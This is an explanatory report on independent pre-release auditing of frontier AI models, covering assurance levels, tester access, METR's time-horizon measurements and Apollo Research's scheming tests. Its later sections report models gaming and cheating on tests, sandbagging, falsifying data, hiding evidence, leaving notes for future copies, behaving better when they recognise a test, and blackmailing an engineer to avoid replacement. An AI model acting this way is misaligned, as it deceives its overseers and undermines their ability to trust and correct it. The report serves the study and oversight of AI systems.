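# Independent audits of frontier AI models before release: who carries them out, what they cover and what is missing

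## What an independent audit is, and how a model reaches release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. An independent audit checks the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. The developer neither owns nor governs the auditor, which works from evidence the public cannot see. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also test their own models before release, and they usually publish results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards.

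Outsiders check some frontier AI models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice up to January 2026 and found that a select few evaluators got early or privileged access, while most had the same access as ordinary users. Companies took part voluntarily, under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw. The clearest pressure to make outside checks mandatory came from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies could also decline to sign. The paper advocates more outside scrutiny as well as surveying practice. Its more than 40 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test frontier models.

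### From training to release

Suppose a company builds a model called Alder. During training, the company uses large amounts of data to adjust the model step by step, and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. An outsider with access at this stage could compare the company's computing records with its declared training runs to look for undeclared models. Tests on several checkpoints would show how an ability grew, such as whether Alder's skill at writing attack code appeared gradually or all at once. Developers' safety policies commonly provide for some testing this early. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timelines for evaluation before deployment, during training and after deployment. The company promises to run these tests whether or not an outsider takes part.

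Next, the company's staff may start using Alder to write software or run experiments before any customer can use it. Outsiders see very little of this stage, which is called internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues point out that internal tools can have broader permissions than the public product, and that a model can cause harm without being released. An evaluator who tests only the public version of Alder would miss both risks.

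Most outside testing with privileged access happens late, on a near-final version of the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators seldom got access more than a few weeks before launch, and companies often cut testing to days. Some companies also updated the model during testing, which invalidated earlier results.

Alder keeps changing after it goes on sale. The company may connect it to a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' questions to a cheaper model, and any of these can change what a malicious user can do with it. A test result from before launch is therefore valid only for a limited time, and usually no one knows how long.

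Checking a model early leaves time to fix any problems found, but the model is still unfinished. If the check waits until the model is nearly final, it comes when a delay would harm the company most.

### Evaluation, red-teaming, assessment and audit

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter for what a clean result is worth.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, a team gives Alder 50 practice computer networks to break into and counts how many it manages. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failure. Specialists might spend a week trying to make Alder help them write malware, using disguised requests, long conversations or whatever else works. With either method, the model's worst behaviour is at least as bad as the worst that testers find, and may be worse. If a week of red-teaming finds no failures, the model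 may be safe or the team may be weak.

Brundage and colleagues also use the term "verification", which means confirming a specific claim. If the company says Alder refuses nearly all requests for help with weapons, a verifier reruns the test to check whether the result is the same. They use "assessment" to mean evaluation, verification or both.

An audit of Alder would start from a standard, such as the company's published rule that no model is released until certain tests are complete and a named executive has signed off. The auditors would read the release checklist and decision records, repeat a sample of the tests, interview the people who signed, and report whether the company followed its rule. The company could fail this audit even if Alder did well in every evaluation, because it might have skipped a required step. A company can also pass an audit with a dangerous model if the standard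 is weak, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards and industry best practice as well as the company's own promises.

Frontier AI auditing, by their full definition, did not yet exist when they wrote. They still counted a few recent engagements as audits of the lowest grade, but conceded that some other fields would not call work of that depth an audit.

### What an outsider can see

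How much a check can establish depends heavily on the tester's access to the model. The lowest level is black-box access, in which the tester sends Alder a prompt through the public interface and reads the answer, as any customer could. Its practical problems include tight query limits and providers that switch to a weaker version of the model under heavy load without telling anyone.

A "helpful-only" version of Alder comes next, with the safeguards off and little or no training to refuse. The normal version may decline to explain how to exploit a flaw in a bank's software, and a tester cannot tell from the refusal whether it is able to. Testers can find out with the helpful-only version, and can also see how much harm could result if someone broke through the safeguards.

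A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can reveal abilities and risks that the answer alone does not show. Testers learn much less if the company shares only a handful of selected examples instead of the reasoning behind every query.

Full access, or white-box access, also includes the model's internals, meaning the numerical weights that training produced and the activity inside the network as it runs. It allows the deepest technical analysis, but a leak of the weights would give a competitor or a hostile state the model itself.

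The last kind of access concerns the company more than the model, and covers training data, computing records, incident reports, meeting minutes and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues list it separately from the scale of technical access, because an evaluator may interview a safety team without access to the weights. They also put helpful-only versions of the model in this separate group, so the order from least to most access is only approximate.

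As of January 2026, the arrangements known to them that gave evaluators the most access combined testing through an interface, helpful-only versions of the model, access to its chain of thought, limited internal documents, one staff interview and private statements from the company. Evaluators rarely if ever received training data or model internals. Later, in the autumn of 2026, a few outside evaluators began to place staff inside developers.

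Companies have a fair reason to limit auditors' access, because every outsider with deep access could leak sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries: monitored company laptops, work on the premises, and "clean rooms" where auditors can analyse sensitive material without taking it away. Some technical alternatives are newer. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, tried a form of evaluation that protects both sides with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

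### Four levels of assurance

Audits can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how confident a reader can be in an auditor's conclusion. The levels do not grade safety, so a high-level audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
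|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; interface access to several versions, chain of thought, safeguards on or off, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
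| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records from the hardware up | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

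The main dividing line is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because auditors try to detect lies by the company only from AAL-3 upwards. At AAL-1, they take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. For Alder, auditors at AAL-1 might report that they found no sign of reliable help with novel cyberattacks in three weeks of tests through the interface. At AAL-2, they could add that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is designed to be strict enough to support a treaty between rival states.

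Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which they take to include any system no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front, for example those that, within the past year, had produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art.

They also placed the best current practice at AAL-1, the level they propose as a minimum for everyone. Ordinary outside testing in January 2026 fell below it. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, given investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets, and the top two levels "possibly" in 2027. They estimate that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000–600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

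### What the developers say outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, describes outside assessments from the developers' perspective. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out three functions an outside assessment can serve.

In confirmation, outsiders examine work that the developer has already done. They may rerun Alder's tests to see whether they get the same results. They may review the method, asking whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a biological weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or they may trace the whole argument from test results to the decision to release, looking for weak steps such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Rerunning tests requires a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, which the Frontier Model Forum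 admits is often hard to arrange. Outsiders can do the other two reviews from documents, so they can miss errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

Robustness means that the assessors use their own methods to test whether the safety claims hold. This includes attacking the safeguards and usually requires more hands-on use of the model. Supplementation means that outsiders provide skills or capacity the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist helps design a test for Alder.

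Confirmation is the closest to an audit. Supplementation is hardly a check on the company, since the expert works for the company's own team. The "external experts" thanked in a system card may have done only this kind of work. The Frontier Model Forum also says a developer's own staff may carry out robustness assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. It leaves auditing and regulatory compliance out of scope.

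The Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues disagree mainly about who sets the terms. In the Forum's account, developers engage assessors at the times and depths they judge useful, and provide "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, adjust the scope as problems emerge, and draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. Security is a valid argument for the narrower approach, but a company that decides what the minimum is can steer the assessor away from the weakest part of its work, even unintentionally.

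### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Governments first took up outside testing through company promises, well before the White House Accord of 2026. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had committed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that where the commitments mentioned particular systems, they covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, those commitments did not require a company to test a model that only matched the frontier.

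Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a bridge to government action. The text from that month, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), defines its scope by comparing a new model with the same company's most advanced one. Companies promised red-teaming for every major public release in scope, with help from "independent domain experts", on subjects including biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and self-replication. They also promised to publish reports of their safety evaluations. The text does not specify how long the experts should have, what access they should get or whether they could publish their own findings.

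At the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, countries and companies agreed that governments have a role in seeing that external testing occurs, according to the UK government. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 organisations, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made a longer set of commitments. According to AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to assess risks before deployment and to consider results from outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company could meet this commitment by explaining that no outsiders take part.

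The Seoul text went further on consequences by committing signatories to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, with outside input, and judged whether its model had crossed them.

### Five tests of a standing audit regime

A run of outside tests, even good ones, can stop whenever a developer loses interest. A standing audit regime is an arrangement that meets five tests:

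1. It is compulsory for the developers it covers.
2. It recurs.
3. It applies a set standard.
4. Someone other than the client decides who is qualified to audit.
5. A bad finding has a consequence.

Mandatory audits matter most for the companies least inclined to volunteer. They also protect willing companies, because an audit takes money and time, and a developer that accepts one alone gives its rivals an advantage. Audits need to be repeated because Alder changes after launch. Brundage and colleagues would set the frequency according to what is being audited: a yearly or half-yearly review of how the company governs itself, a new review of each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes from day to day.

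Without a set standard, two auditors can examine the same model and reach verdicts that nobody can compare. This was roughly the situation in January 2026, when organisations differed on what counted as a dangerous capability and often did not state their criteria for a pass.

The fourth test comes from the history of financial auditing. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed amid scandal, had paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor had a lot to lose by displeasing it. The United States later created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and disciplines them for misconduct. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They would leave most of the auditing to private organisations because they think governments struggle to hire and keep the specialists.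 Public authorities would set minimum requirements and act against negligent auditors.

The consequence required by the fifth test could be a delayed release, a fine or the loss of a certificate that customers demand. It must not depend on the developer's agreement, because a damaging report on Alder is only advice if the company alone decides what to do about it.

An arrangement could meet all five tests and still produce poor audits. In its inspections, the American accounting board has repeatedly raised concerns about auditors who tick boxes and risk missing the larger problem. A legal duty to audit can make this worse if demand grows faster than the supply of competent auditors. It may also lead small developers to drop a product because they cannot afford the audit.

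## METR's tests of OpenAI models before release

In early 2023, the team that became METR examined early versions of GPT-4 before the model's release in March. The team was then part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. It tested whether GPT-4 could gather money and computing power and copy itself to other machines without human help, and its preliminary finding was that the model could not. The team split off as METR later that year. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, and is funded mainly by private philanthropy. It accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies, but no money.

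OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has let independent evaluators work on early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. The 2023 evaluation was meant to answer a yes-or-no question. For later models, METR also wanted a number so that it could see how quickly their abilities were growing.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests stop being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly, because the test can no longer separate a good model from a better one, and scores on a harder replacement aren't comparable with the old scores. METR's solution was to rate every task by the time a skilled human needs for it, which puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains this method for lay readers. METR's first collection of tasks,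 from March 2025, ranged from 66 small steps in software work, which take a person between one and 30 seconds each, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

The human time for each task is the average among people who completed it, or an estimate if nobody did, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum writer. METR then has the model attempt the same tasks and records how often it succeeds at each. Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to them, a smooth S-shaped line that falls from near 100% to near zero. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

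Suppose METR tests Alder, the invented model from the previous section, on tasks of four lengths, with 20 attempts at each length.

| Time a skilled human needs | Alder's successes in 20 attempts | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 | 90% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 13 | 65% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 35% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 10% | 11% |

The curve is success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a task takes a human, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The best fit has h at two hours and b very close to 1. At t = 2 hours the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so Alder's 50% time horizon is two hours, although it never attempted a two-hour task. The same curve gives 80% at about 30 minutes. METR also publishes this 80% horizon, which is always much shorter than the 50% horizon.

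The two hours in Alder's time horizon describe how hard a task is for a person. Alder itself might finish the task in five minutes. It also fails about one in three of the one-hour tasks, so it cannot be trusted with every task shorter than two hours.

The method also needs tasks that the model fails. If Alder had succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts in every row, the data would not show where the curve falls, and the horizon would be a guess about tasks outside the test. In a real case described by Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.6, but the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so the uncertainty ranged from five hours to 66.

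### o3 and the dispute over testing time

METR published its results for o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, on 16 April 2025 and called the evaluation preliminary. OpenAI had asked it to examine how well o3 could work on its own and to look at reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The model's 50% horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes, a figure that tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Reward hacking was common among that spring's models. In June, METR wrote that the newest models had altered tests or scoring code, or had found an existing answer that the scorer used to check their work, and that this often worked.

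METR said it had relatively little time with o3 and tested it only in simple set-ups, so more effort might have brought out more ability. A questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, asked OpenAI for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. OpenAI chose "over 2 weeks" rather than the next option, "over 3 weeks". The evaluator with the longest access may not have been METR.

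These two accounts are compatible. Two to three weeks was generous at a time when companies often allowed only days, but it is still short for this kind of test. METR has to run long tasks repeatedly, read through the attempts to find out which successes are real, and try different set-ups in case the first one held the model back. In its answer, OpenAI gave the duration but did not argue that it was enough. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators had higher usage limits than ordinary customers, but any cap on queries reduces how much testing they can do in that time.

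The answers about access were more favourable to OpenAI. Evaluators had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as launch candidates, and at least one had used a model without safety training or filters. None could adjust the model's training or inspect its internal workings. Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything they had learned before release, but they could freely publish what they found by testing the public version. OpenAI had the final say over what its system card included about their work.

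### GPT-5: reading the model's reasoning

A low score on any capability test may be misleading, because a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly. METR checked for this when it tested GPT-5 in August 2025. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. Apollo Research's tests for deceptive behaviour examine deliberate underperformance more closely.

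METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about things outsiders could not see. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements and its review of the reasoning were not misleading. The checklist widened the test to cover the company as well as the model, but METR had to take the answers largely on trust, as auditors do at the lowest of the four assurance levels.

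According to figures quoted by tdo, METR measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Lee gives three hours for the same model. The figures probably differ because METR moved to a larger collection of tasks, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls Time Horizon 1.1. Comparing horizons from different years therefore requires checking which collection was used for each.

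In assessing GPT-5, METR also considered the models that might follow it. Two of the dangers it worried about could arise inside a company before any public release: a model that automates AI research, and a model that copies itself and runs outside anyone's control. A test just before launch would come too late for either, so METR asked whether further modest improvements on GPT-5 might bring them about. In its November 2025 report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR restated its conclusion that this was very unlikely unless progress broke sharply from its trend or the models changed in some way that mattered for these risks. It also set out to extend the forecast over the following six months. The forecast gives some protection against dangers that appear between tests, but only if the trend continues.

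METR published its GPT-5 report with parts removed. Sato, a METR employee, listed them on LessWrong: details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August. He said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. That is believable, since METR had published its verdict and main results. But the checklist answers were part of the reason to trust those results, and readers could not see the full questions and answers.

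### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

In a statement of 19 November 2025, OpenAI described three kinds of outside assessment. One is independent evaluation, in which organisations such as METR apply their own methods to an early model. Another is methodology review, in which outsiders examine tests that OpenAI has already run. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because of concern that someone might retrain it for biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders have the equipment to run such retraining at scale, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its method and results with reviewers. It changed parts of the procedure on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting other recommendations.

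The third kind is expert probing. For GPT-5, OpenAI invited biology specialists to plan their own scenarios with a helpful-only version of the model. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The Frontier Model Forum calls this supplementation.

OpenAI offers all its assessors payment in money, credits for using its models, or both. Some decline, and the company says that payment never depends on the result. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but a milder one remains, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending OpenAI. METR's refusal of money reduces this pressure but does not remove it, because METR needs early access to do its work and only the developer can grant that.

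The more serious restriction is that OpenAI reviews and approves what assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The sample contract clauses attached to the statement allow assessors to publish for research or educational purposes if they disclose no confidential information and first get OpenAI's written approval. The clauses define confidential information broadly, to include the outputs of any model the public cannot use, anything an assessor discovers with such a model, and the terms of the contract itself. One clause ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

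Because OpenAI never releases its helpful-only versions, the definition as published would keep findings from them confidential even after the ordinary model had gone on sale. OpenAI can still approve their publication, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular. The clauses give assessors rights over their research, subject to these limits, but no power to delay a release.

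### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three time horizons

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a numerical result. It had access to the final model, a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual guard rails, and the model's unedited chain of thought (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its agent software and new answers to a questionnaire about the company's risks. METR does not report how long the testing lasted.

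METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, which lets a model alternate between reasoning and acting. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's rate may partly reflect how the test was worded.

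METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which put Sol's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored roughly the same, and with Anthropic's stronger Claude Mythos. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. When it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours.

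Alder's results help explain the spread. Suppose that in ten of its 18 failures on the 16-hour tasks, it cheated and got the right answer. If METR counts those attempts as failures, the horizon stays at two hours. If METR discards them, the success rate on those tasks goes from 2 in 20 to 2 in 10, and the horizon rises to about two and a quarter hours. If METR counts them as successes, the rate rises to 12 in 20 and the horizon to more than eight hours. Relabelling ten of the 80 attempts as successes quadruples the horizon because all ten were on the longest tasks, where other results constrain the curve least.

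None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data for Sol. The highest figure was also far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. For these reasons, METR declined to treat any of the three results as a robust measurement.

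METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research work, that it would not allow fully automated AI research, and that it did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on dangerous capabilities. This conclusion may well be correct, but METR based it mainly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on extrapolating the long-term trend in AI abilities, and its own test contributed little.

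METR's own observations and incidents reported by OpenAI showed that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR nevertheless found this somewhat reassuring, because the misbehaviour was fairly open, OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and the company had passed the information on. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. It gave some of the credit to OpenAI's policy of not training the model's chain of thought to look harmless, since such training would teach a model to hide its intentions.

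METR acknowledged that this argument depends on the misbehaviour staying clumsy. In one reported incident, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and METR saw Sol reasoning at length about being tested. If the next model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that it had only learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-release test could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Later in 2026, METR did some work inside OpenAI.

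METR's Sol report opens with a note on independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone at their request. A review limited to confidential material is narrower than the check for "factual accuracy" in OpenAI's November statement. But METR also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still supported the arrangement as a way to work out how outside testing should run before anyone makes it formal.

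### Why the measurements are getting harder

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update on publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. They also state in the rest of the title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The update is relevant to pre-release tests because METR uses the same kind of measure in both.

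Part of the problem is a shortage of hard enough tasks, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown. METR responded by adding tasks that would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. AI abilities were still growing exponentially on work that a computer can check.

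A program marked every task in the original collection, which excluded tasks requiring judgement, where people could reasonably disagree about the result. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which also works best where a program can check them, as in coding and mathematics. The old tasks may therefore have favoured what the models had practised most. In the update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work was needed.

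Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, had gone further and argued that almost nothing of substance can be learned from the time horizon. He objected that the humans who set the times were a small and unrepresentative group, and that the tasks left out ordinary features of work such as dealing with other people, scarce resources and mistakes with serious consequences. METR had itself listed most of these differences between its tasks and real ones. They are good reasons not to treat a two-hour horizon as two hours of a programmer's job, but weaker reasons not to compare one model with another on the same tasks.

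Internal company records suggest that models handle much shorter tasks in daily work than their test scores imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research task at which their models succeed 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and nine for Google. Others' estimates based on general test scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold correction would leave the test-based estimates three or four times as long.

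The trend over time looks more robust than any single model's horizon. In his reanalysis of 29 November, ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, and accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The analysis is new, AI wrote nearly all of its code, and it could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might also change the trend. If it holds up, it is more reassuring for forecasters than for pre-release testers, who have to judge one particular model, often within a few weeks.

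## Apollo Research's tests for deceptive behaviour

Apollo Research tests whether a model secretly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's intentions, which researchers call scheming. *Scheming research*, a page on Apollo's own website, lists 16 engagements for developers' system cards between August 2024 and July 2026: 12 with OpenAI, three with Anthropic and one with Meta.

### How a scheming test works

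Apollo puts a model in a made-up job with tools, files and a goal. The files contain information showing that the goal conflicts with the developer's wishes. The testers watch whether the model acts on this information, and whether it does so openly.

Suppose Apollo's researchers instruct a model called Alder to raise a farm's crop yields whatever the consequences, a job that requires arithmetic. One of its files is a memo saying that the developer plans to remove Alder's arithmetic skills if it scores above 50% on a coming test. Alder then takes the test. If it scores 95% in runs without the memo and 45% in runs with it, and it mentions the risk of losing the skill in its chain of thought, the result is positive for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because Alder has hidden an ability to protect its goal.

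Other scenarios give the model a chance to switch off monitoring, copy itself to another computer or falsify data. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports, for example, that GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid a regulatory violation and used forbidden tools after explicitly promising not to. Testers may also ask the model afterwards what it did. A repeated lie is better evidence of deception than a single false number.

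A model may give a false number by mistake rather than to deceive, and its chain of thought is often the best evidence of which happened. Testers also have to consider how hard the scenario pushed the model. In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that several of the six frontier models it examined could scheme when strongly nudged towards a goal. GPT-5's deceptiveness also depended heavily on the goals in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any user's message. A positive result under this much pressure shows that a model can deceive and sometimes will, but gives little idea of how often it would deceive an ordinary user.

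### The early version of Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to examine an early snapshot, in case its own assessment had blind spots. According to Apollo's summary, which Anthropic published in the model's system card, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception under questioning. It tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. It was also able to underperform deliberately when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

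Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. The snapshot was less able than two earlier Claude models to sabotage other AI systems. But it schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it, either publicly or inside Anthropic.

Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests and attributed most of it to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts. For example, when a prompt gave an early version the role of a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only dataset containing harmful system prompts from fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. They restored the data, but Anthropic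 did not think the omission was the sole cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to the training.

Anthropic's explanation is consistent with Apollo's set-up. Most of the scenarios used prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also said that artificial details, such as a company named "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk uncertain. It still called the increase from the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning.

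Anthropic's system card has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, Anthropic believed the final version behaved roughly like other released models. So although Apollo found that an early version behaved badly, the judgement that the final version was better is Anthropic's own.

Some evidence supports that judgement. When a system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products, early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model returned to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. But Anthropic's own tests found that extreme acts of self-preservation, though rare and hard to produce, were more common than in earlier models. In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs even when its planned replacement shared its values, though the scenario was designed so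 that its only other option was to accept being replaced. Apollo had advised against the snapshot, so Anthropic did not strictly overrule it by releasing a later version, but a retest would have shown whether the advice still applied.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for these tests than for tests of skill. A coding task still measures ability when the model knows it is being tested, provided it tries, but a scheming test is meant to show how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that a model may act more honestly if it infers that it must look safe to be released.

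Claude Opus 4 rarely remarked on being tested. Anthropic ran an automated check on 414 transcripts from the final model and found possible signs of evaluation awareness in five. Four months later, Apollo reported strong evaluation awareness in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with evidence of sandbagging.

A study that Apollo and OpenAI published in September 2025 measured how much this recognition matters. Its main purpose was to test whether training could reduce covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule or hides something relevant. The researchers ran controlled stress tests in deliberately unusual situations and tried a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. According to Apollo, the training significantly reduced scheming but did not eliminate it. The improvement was harder to interpret because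 some of it might have come from the models' growing ability to recognise the tests.

The researchers therefore edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and compared its behaviour with and without the thought that it was being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, reports that removing this thought raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates probably differ because researchers can remove the thought only from runs that contain it and insert it only into runs that do not.

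This is much better evidence than a simple comparison of aware and unaware runs, which cannot rule out that the scenarios that look most like tests are also the ones where deception is least tempting. By changing only the reasoning, the researchers showed that a model's belief that it was being tested affected its behaviour. The effect was large, but o3 still acted covertly in more than one run in eight while reasoning that it might be in a test. The experiment may also understate the effect, because deleting the words about a test may not stop the model from recognising one.

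### Apollo's assessments in 2026

Anthropic gave Apollo Research a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, but Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical commentary on the system card, says Apollo declined because the model was so aware of being evaluated that Apollo could not produce meaningful results. The commentator objected that Anthropic had treated this as a procedural footnote.

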